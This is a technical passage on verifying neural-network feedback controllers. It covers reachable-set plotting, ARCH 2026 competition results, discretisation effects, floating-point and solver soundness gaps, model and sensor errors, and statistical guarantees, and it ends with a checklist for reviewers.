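Each direction gives a line that the set touches but does not cross. The lines for several directions enclose the set in a polygon. To draw a projection, the program only needs directions whose entries are zero for the hidden coordinates, so it never has to compute the set's corners. *A brief introduction to JuliaReach* demonstrates this on a random box in 100 dimensions, which has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ corners. Finding the furthest point in one direction took 97 nanoseconds.

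The polygon is slightly too large. Around a circle of radius 1, four directions give a square whose corners are 0.41 outside the circle. With eight directions the error is 0.08, and about 70 are needed to reduce it to 0.001. The error falls with the square of the number of directions, so reducing it tenfold takes about three times as many directions.

LazySets, the set library behind JuliaReach, draws two-dimensional sets this way by default. According to JuliaReach's *General sets (LazySet)*, the default error is 0.001, though some set types, such as polyhedra, ignore this setting. The error is absolute, so a drawing may not show the shape of a very small set. For example, after ten steps the loop x⁺ = Mx has shrunk its initial square to a set with half-widths of 0.0003 and 0.0002, and even the bounding box of that set is within the tolerance.

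The default has also changed between versions. JuliaReach's *Set Interfaces*, which documents an older version, describes a plot command that draws only the bounding box. The square's image after one step is a parallelogram with an area of 0.61, but this command would draw it as a box with an area of 2.85.

A polygon drawn from support directions is always convex, so it cannot show dents or holes in the set. According to JuliaReach, plots of non-convex sets "can be misleading". For example, the L-shaped set that a ReLU makes from a slanted segment would appear as a filled triangle, and an obstacle in the corner of the L would seem to be inside the set.

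The remedy is to divide a non-convex set into convex pieces and draw each one. This can take a lot of computation for hybrid zonotopes. The double integrator's fifth backward set, for example, has 85 binary factors, so drawing it exactly would mean finding every non-empty piece among up to 2⁸⁵.

Curved sets have a similar problem. A polynomial zonotope cannot be converted exactly to an ordinary zonotope or a polytope, and Althoff and colleagues list only outer approximations for these conversions in CORA. A drawing made from such an approximation is therefore larger than the computed set.

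Polytopes in half-space form are exact but can be slow to project. MPT, the toolbox that Karg and Lucia used, works with such polytopes. An answer to Morteza in *n-dimensional Polyhedron plotting using 2-dimensional plot commamnd* explains that a four-dimensional polytope has to be projected before plotting. The classical projection method eliminates one unplotted variable at a time by combining every upper bound on it with every lower bound. Eliminating two variables can turn 40 inequalities into 40,000, most of them redundant.

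### The space between the runs and the outer set

Many plots show simulated runs on top of an outer set, usually with space between the two. This space may consist of states the loop cannot reach, in which case the outer set is loose. It may also contain reachable states that the simulations missed.

In the one-dimensional loop with starts in [−2.001, 2.001], the true reachable set after 18 steps is [−3.48, 3.48], but nearly all runs are close to 0 by then. The probability that a thousand random runs are all within [−1, 1] at step 18 is 0.43. If they are, a plot would show a small cluster of points inside a much larger set, making the exact set look very loose. A single run from the endpoint 2.001 would reach the edge of the set and show that it isn't loose.

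It therefore helps to add runs from the corners of the initial set and from an adversarial search. If these runs reach the edge of the outer set, the set is tight there. If they don't, the plot doesn't show whether the set is tight, but an inner approximation of the reachable set may.

States in the gaps of an inner approximation may still reach a goal. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* draws inner backward sets for the goal as a union of polygons. A coarse grid leaves clear gaps between the polygons, because the bounds on the network were too loose to prove anything for some cells. Finer grids filled much of this space. The drawing also shows sample states from the polygons and their successors, which all land in the goal. These samples don't add to the proof, but a successor outside the goal would have revealed a programming error.

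Level lines of the value function can make a start look safer than it is, because the function measures how close the run comes to the limit, not how far the start is from an unsafe start. In the one-dimensional loop, a run that starts at 2 stays there, so its smallest margin over ten steps is 1, the distance to the limit at 3. For a start at 2.017, the smallest margin is already 0. Level lines that are close together are a sign of such a steep drop.

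### The docking plot of 2026

CORA's result for the spacecraft docking benchmark is "unknown", and its plot shows the horizontal position over 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues comment that the simulations seem stable while the reachable set "explodes over time".

The requirement limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 + 2nr, where r is the distance to the other spacecraft and n = 0.001027, so it limits position only indirectly. A spacecraft that obeys this limit moves at most about 21 m in 40 seconds. Since its horizontal position starts between 70 and 106 m, it has to stay between about 49 and 127 m. The plot's axis runs from −50 to 200 m. If the plotted set extends beyond 49 to 127 m, either the spacecraft can break the speed limit or the set includes positions it can't reach.

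The simulations suggest that the set is too large, but they don't prove it. In the worst corner of the initial set, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. A gain of 0.008 m/s there would violate the requirement but would be too small to notice on an axis that covers 250 m. JuliaReach verified the benchmark for starts with up to half the maximum speed along each axis, so only the faster starts remain undecided.

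Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. This can't fully explain CORA's result, because the reachable set grows whether or not it is compared with a limit.

They also report that the specification cannot appear in JuliaReach's position plot because it involves all four states. A plot of the margin, 0.2 + 2nr minus the speed, would solve this, since the requirement holds as long as the margin stays at or above zero. The cruise control plots come close to this by showing the actual and required gaps as two bands over time. The requirement holds if the bands never overlap, but it may also hold when they do, because the difference between the two gaps can still be positive in every run. Plotting the difference is therefore better there too.

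### Time in the drawings

A plot that shows the sets only at the sampling instants can have misleading gaps. At its initial speed of 1.5 m/s, the unicycle moves 0.3 m between commands, while its initial set is only 0.05 m wide. The first few sets would therefore appear as small, separate boxes, and an obstacle between two of them would look harmless even though the vehicle would hit it.

Even a tool that computes sets covering the whole motion may not plot all of them. CROWN-Reach's plot for the quadrotor shows only a sample of the computed sets over time, to keep the picture readable.

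Drawing sets that cover time intervals can also make a result look worse than it is. The unicycle reaches its goal only at the last moment, so the set for the final interval includes states from just before it arrives. JuliaReach evaluated the final set at exactly ten seconds and drew this smaller set in orange.

Plots of one state variable against another do not show time. In a plot of angle against velocity, the single pendulum's early states, with angles of up to 1.175, would appear to violate the limit of 1. A plot against time is needed to see that the limit did not yet apply.

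### Volume in many dimensions

Papers often compare sets by volume, which exaggerates differences when there are many state variables. In 12 dimensions, halving a box's width along every axis leaves 1/4,096 of its volume, and a box with a tenth of the volume is only about 17% narrower along each axis on average. In n dimensions, the average ratio of widths is the nth root of the ratio of volumes.

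Drawings also don't show how much a set's volume depends on its shape. A 12-dimensional ball fills only 0.03% of the smallest box that contains it, but in each coordinate plane it appears as a disc that fills 79% of a square.

In the quadrotor benchmark, six of the 12 state variables start at exactly 0, so the initial set has zero volume and the ratio of a later set's volume to the initial volume is meaningless.

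Reduced initial sets need the same conversion. CORA verified the cart-pole benchmark after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width along each of four axes, which leaves 16% of the area in a two-dimensional plot but only 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after shrinking the initial set to 1% of its width in each of the six variables that vary, which leaves a trillionth of the six-dimensional volume.

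### What a caption must state

The caption of CORA's cart-pole plot does not mention the smaller initial set, which the reader has to find in the text. A caption should state:

- for each set, whether it is exact, an outer or inner approximation, or a cloud of samples
- which variables the drawing shows, and whether it is a projection or a slice, with the hidden values if it is a slice
- whether the sets cover only the sampling instants or also the motion between them, and up to what time
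- which initial set the calculation used, if it differs from the one in the requirement
- how many runs the drawing includes, and how their starts were chosen
- how large the drawing error is, if it is comparable to the sets or the gaps between them
- the computed verdict, with the smallest margin

The caption should also describe any change to the model. In the tool immrax, the network updates its command continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command until the next sample. With continuous updates, the single pendulum violates its requirement, although the other three tools verified the original version. Without a note about the change, plots of the two versions would seem to contradict each other.

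## Checking whether a verified result can be trusted

A "verified" result is a theorem about a mathematical model that a program has proved. The real system can still fail if it differs from the model, if the formal requirement is weaker than the intended one, or if the program made a numerical error. The yearly ARCH competition shows some of these problems in practice, because several tools work on the same benchmarks.

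### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues published the 2026 results on July 3. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. The benchmarks split into 23 instances with different controllers, requirements or starting conditions:

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | No result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
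| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

CORA's total of 14 includes the cart-pole, but only with the reduced initial set, which has 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach could not verify one of the navigation controllers, and its table omits that instance instead of listing it as unknown. The spacecraft docking benchmark and the full cart-pole are the only ones on which no tool reached a verdict.

Eight of the 23 instances come from one benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Every second, a network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The written requirement must hold for every choice, but the tools fix one rule for the pilot, either "always the middle acceleration" or "always the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder". For an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the instance with the first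 rule and falsified the one with the second. The written requirement therefore fails at that climb rate, although the tables list the first instance as "verified". Even the second rule does not cover every choice, because it picks the most dangerous acceleration one second at a time. A different sequence could be worse over ten seconds, since the network's advice depends on where the aircraft is.

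The navigation benchmark shows that the way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. Its two controllers have the same architecture and task, but one was trained on sets of states and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the point-trained one in 411.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 22 seconds for the set-trained controller, after splitting the initial set into 25 pieces, and 135 seconds for the other, after splitting it into 640. The difference suggests that anyone who plans to verify a controller should consider verification before training it. It does not show that one controller is safer, since both satisfy the requirement.

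CORA also verified the 12-state quadrotor, in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach verified it in 58 minutes with 1,024 pieces. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the tools use different set shapes and share little code, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. However, both tools read the same benchmark files, so an error in those files could still affect both results.

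Running times are harder to compare than verdicts, even on the same hardware. The tools are written in different programming languages, and their developers tune the settings for each benchmark. A new user with a new problem would have to find good settings first. When Akinwande and colleagues audited their own comparison, they found they had run CORA with one default configuration throughout. Switching to CORA's own settings for each benchmark changed none of its verdicts but made the sets it computed smaller.

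### How the model of time changes the verdict

The competition's benchmarks are in continuous time, with commands held between samples. Akinwande and colleagues discretised the plants with Euler's method, which assumes a constant rate of change over each step. Three requirements that CORA verified in the competition are false in the discretised versions.

Two of these involve a cart on a spring, which a rotating arm pushes with a force of at most 0.1. Both papers use the same starting states, around position −0.76 and velocity −0.44, and the same goal, a position in [−0.1, 0.2] and a velocity in [−0.9, −0.6]. Each of two controllers must bring the cart to the goal within five seconds, with a new command every 0.5 seconds. All four competition tools verified both controllers, although immrax used a different model of the commands.

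The verdicts differ because the Euler approximation carries the cart too far from the origin of the position–velocity plane. Without any push, the real cart circles the origin at a constant distance of 0.88, and after five seconds it is at (0.206, −0.854), only 0.006 outside the goal. Each Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies the distance by √1.25, so after ten steps it is 3.05 times as large and the cart is at (1.51, −2.21). That is 1.86 from the goal, and the arm can shift the cart by at most 0.87. The goal is also out of reach at every earlier step. No controller could pass the discretised test, so failing it is not evidence against these two.

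The third case is the single pendulum, whose angle must be in [0, 1] from 0.5 to 1 second. Both papers use the same initial set, time step and required range. Euler's method updates the angle using the velocity from the start of each step, so a torque affects the angle one step late. Under constant acceleration, the computed angle changes 10% less over the first ten steps than the true angle. That is probably enough to keep the computed angle from reaching [0, 1] by 0.5 seconds.

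The pendulum also misses the deadline in immrax's model, where the network updates its command continuously. A verdict that changes this easily suggests that the real loop only narrowly meets the requirement.

In these examples the altered models made a good controller look bad, but the opposite can happen too. The one-dimensional plant in continuous time is ẋ = 0.405(x + 2u). Suppose a retrained network outputs −2.8x near 0:

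| Model | Law near 0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| command held for one time unit, exact solution | x⁺ = −1.3x | unstable |
| command held for one time unit, Euler step | x⁺ = −0.87x | stable |
| command updated continuously | ẋ = −1.87x | stable |

If the real controller holds its command, the real loop moves away from 0, even though a correct proof for either of the last two models would certify it. To apply a proof for one model to another, one needs a bound on the difference between them, and can then include that difference in the calculation as a disturbance.

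### A requirement that contradicts its results

The attitude control benchmark lists an unsafe set that the system should not reach within three seconds. According to its description, the aim is to show that this specification does *not* hold. But CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the system avoids the set, so if their proofs are correct, no violation exists. The description was probably meant to say that the system does not reach the unsafe set.

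The result from immrax is also unclear. The table lists the benchmark as falsified, but according to the accompanying text, the tool verified it. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) contradict themselves in the same way in the previous year's competition report, and also state that immrax found a counterexample. Readers cannot tell from either report which result is correct. A published counterexample, consisting of one starting state and its run, would settle the question.

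### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after every operation. Even the two-neuron network can violate a proved property this way. In exact arithmetic its output never exceeds 1 in magnitude. In single precision, the representable numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, and those between 2 and 4 are twice as far apart. For x = 2 − 2⁻²³, the sum x + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds to 3. Evaluating

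1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

from left to right then gives −1 − 2⁻²³, or about −1.00000012. This is harmless with an actuator limit of 1.2. With a limit of exactly 1, the proof that every command is admissible would be correct for the real-number network but false for the one that runs.

Adding the same terms in another order, (ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1)) + 1, gives exactly −1. The clipped form −1 + ReLU(2 − ReLU(x + 1)) gives exactly −1 for every x ≥ 1, so clipping the output in the last step is better.

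Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker can use such differences to change a network's behaviour completely. They hid small detector neurons in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Others detect the order of additions, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On the same graphics processor and library, one altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

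They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. All of them caught the easiest one. (The hardest one did not actually appear in any of the eight environments in which they ran the network, although a possible order of additions triggers it.)

These networks were sabotaged, and they classify images instead of controlling a plant. An ordinary controller's rounding errors are usually tiny. But one of the verifiers that failed was β-CROWN, and CROWN-Reach builds on the same family of methods. The result also shows that rounding its own bounds outwards doesn't make a verifier safe for deployment, because this guarantees bounds only on the real-number network.

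Szász and colleagues prove that a guarantee from interval bounds extends to the deployed network if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap between verification and deployment for certificates based on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

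Another, simpler remedy in a feedback loop is to bound the rounding error and treat it as a disturbance. In the one-dimensional example, the interval [−1.5, 1.5] maps into [−1.25, 1.25], so an error of 10⁻⁷ does not affect the result. In Karg and Lucia's oscillator, the corner of the initial set has no margin, so any error in the wrong direction invalidates the proof.

Converting a network between file formats can cause larger errors than rounding. For immrax, Akinwande and colleagues had to convert the networks and checked that the outputs agreed to within 10⁻⁴. That is close enough for comparing tools, but a safety proof needs a margin that covers the difference.

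### Solver tolerances

MILP solvers also work with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. A solver typically accepts a value for a binary variable if it is within about 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. In the encoding y ≤ z + Mt, a neuron that is on should have t = 0 and y = z. If the solver accepts t = 10⁻⁵ instead, the neuron's output can be too large by up to 10 when M = 10⁶, but by at most 0.0001 when M = 10.

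This error adds behaviour that the network does not have, so it causes false alarms rather than false proofs. Mixing very large and very small numbers in the same problem can make the solver's arithmetic unreliable, which can lead to false proofs. Szász and colleagues repeated an earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in the verifier. Three of the verifiers they tested missed the planted behaviour, and all three use some form of optimisation.

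A tool can also compute an invalid outer set by reading the wrong number from the solver. When a MILP solver maximises the next state, it tracks the best solution found so far and a proved upper bound, and it stops once the two are close. With a typical tolerance of 0.01%, it could stop with a best solution of 1.2499 and a bound of 1.25. Only the bound is valid for an outer set, because the true maximum may be above 1.2499. Akinwande and colleagues ran OvertPoly with the solver's default settings, so it is worth checking which number that tool reads, and the same applies to any other tool that uses a MILP solver.

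### Errors in the plant model

The plant's equations are always an approximation, even though the network is a known function. If the true coefficient in the one-dimensional plant is 1.6 instead of 1.5, the unstable equilibrium moves from 2 to 1.667. An error of less than 7% therefore removes a sixth of the safe set, and a proof for [−1.9, 1.9] no longer applies. The proof for [−1.5, 1.5] holds for every coefficient from 1.5 up to 1.667, so a slightly smaller invariant set can be the better result.

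A reviewer should also check which disturbances the proof allows. JuliaReach, for example, models the unicycle's acceleration error of up to 10⁻⁴ as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

The distinction probably matters little for an error that small, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. Consider a frictionless cart on a spring, ẍ = −x + w, that starts at rest at 0. A constant force w = 0.1 never moves it further than 0.2. A force of the same strength that changes sign every half period adds 0.2 to the swing each time, so the cart is 1.0 from the centre after about 16 seconds.

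### Errors in the measured state

Many controllers have to estimate the state, for example from camera images. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies such a controller for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a simple formula turns these into a steering command. The aircraft starts on the centreline and has to stay within 10 m of it for 20 seconds.

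No one can prove a bound on the network's error for every possible image, so Lin and colleagues measured the errors on simulated test images. They used value functions to compute whether the worst errors within a given bound could push the aircraft off the runway. The result depends on a few large errors. The starting state was safe for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors, but with bounds that covered 99.7%, the same controller failed, although other steering gains still passed.

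The proof guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway only if every error stays within the bounds. A 20-second run at ten images per second has 200 images. If their errors were independent, at least one would exceed the 99.68% bounds in 47% of runs. The proof does not cover those runs, although a single large error may well do no harm. The proof also does not cover weather or lighting that the test images lack.

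Random testing cannot replace the worst-case calculation. In a second example, with a rover among obstacles, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, using random estimation errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the value function identified, because random errors partly cancel while the worst errors keep pushing the rover in the same direction.

### Sets learned from samples

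When no usable model exists, runs of the real system or a simulator can still support a statistical claim. Suppose N runs from independent random starts all satisfy the requirement. If more than a fraction ε of all starts led to a violation, the chance of seeing none in N runs would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001 and N = 2,995, that chance is below 5%, so 2,995 successful runs give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of starts lead to a violation.

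That statement can be true of an unsafe loop, such as the one-dimensional loop with starts in [−2.001, 2.001], where about 0.05% of the starts are bad.

The same reasoning applies to a reachable set learned from samples. Take the interval between the lowest and the highest of N sampled end states. The chance that a new run has a probability of more than ε of ending outside this interval is

(1 − ε)ᴺ + Nε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹.

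For a thousand runs and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.0005, so the interval almost certainly contains at least 99% of future end states. But this doesn't limit how far outside the interval the rest can fall. In the one-dimensional example, runs from the few bad starts can end far outside the learned interval.

*Conformal prediction* gives a similar guarantee for more complicated sets. It scores each test run by how far the run strays from a prediction, then uses one of the highest scores as the radius of the set. With 999 test runs, using the 990th smallest score gives a set that contains a new run with at least 99% probability. This probability is an average over draws of both the 999 runs and the new one, so the set built from a particular 999 runs may contain new runs less than 99% of the time.

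All these guarantees require new runs to come from the same distribution as the samples. A worn actuator, an attacker, or an operator who prefers unusual starting states can break that assumption. The guarantees also apply only to the length of the sampled runs.

Sampling is especially risky for the one-step invariance test, because the induction behind invariance needs every state in the set to pass. Suppose 99.9% of the states in a set stay in it for one step. Even if every step were an independent draw with that probability, a run would have only a 37% chance of staying in the set for 1,000 steps. In reality, the states after the first step follow a different distribution, and the dynamics may steer every run towards the 0.1% of states that leave the set.

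### A checklist for reviewers

- Write the proved claim as one sentence that includes the initial set, the network file, the plant model, the disturbances and the horizon. Any reduction of the original problem belongs in that sentence.
- Replace the network with one that always outputs 0 and run the verification again. If the result is still "verified", check whether the requirement is too weak to test the controller.
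- Add a starting state that is known to fail. The tool must not return "verified".
- Simulate runs from random starts, from the corners of the initial set and from an adversarial search. A state clearly outside the computed outer sets reveals an error in the tool or a mismatch between the two models.
- Confirm that the model holds or updates the commands as the real controller does. If the model uses Euler's method, repeat the calculation with a smaller integration step but the same interval between commands.
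- Find the smallest margin in the proof and compare it with the combined effect of rounding, file conversion and solver tolerances.
- For a MILP, check that the constants M are valid but not needlessly large, and that the tool reads the proved bound.
- Increase the disturbance until the proof fails, and compare that value with the measured error of the plant model.
- Compare the deployed network with the verified one, including its precision, software library and batch size.
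- Ask where each bound on the sensor error comes from, and which conditions the data covered.
- For a statistical guarantee, ask for the sampling distribution, the number of runs and the confidence level. Check whether the probability applies to a whole run, a single step or a single image.
- Repeat the most important result with a second tool that uses a different method. If the verdicts differ, ask for the counterexample and run it on the original model.
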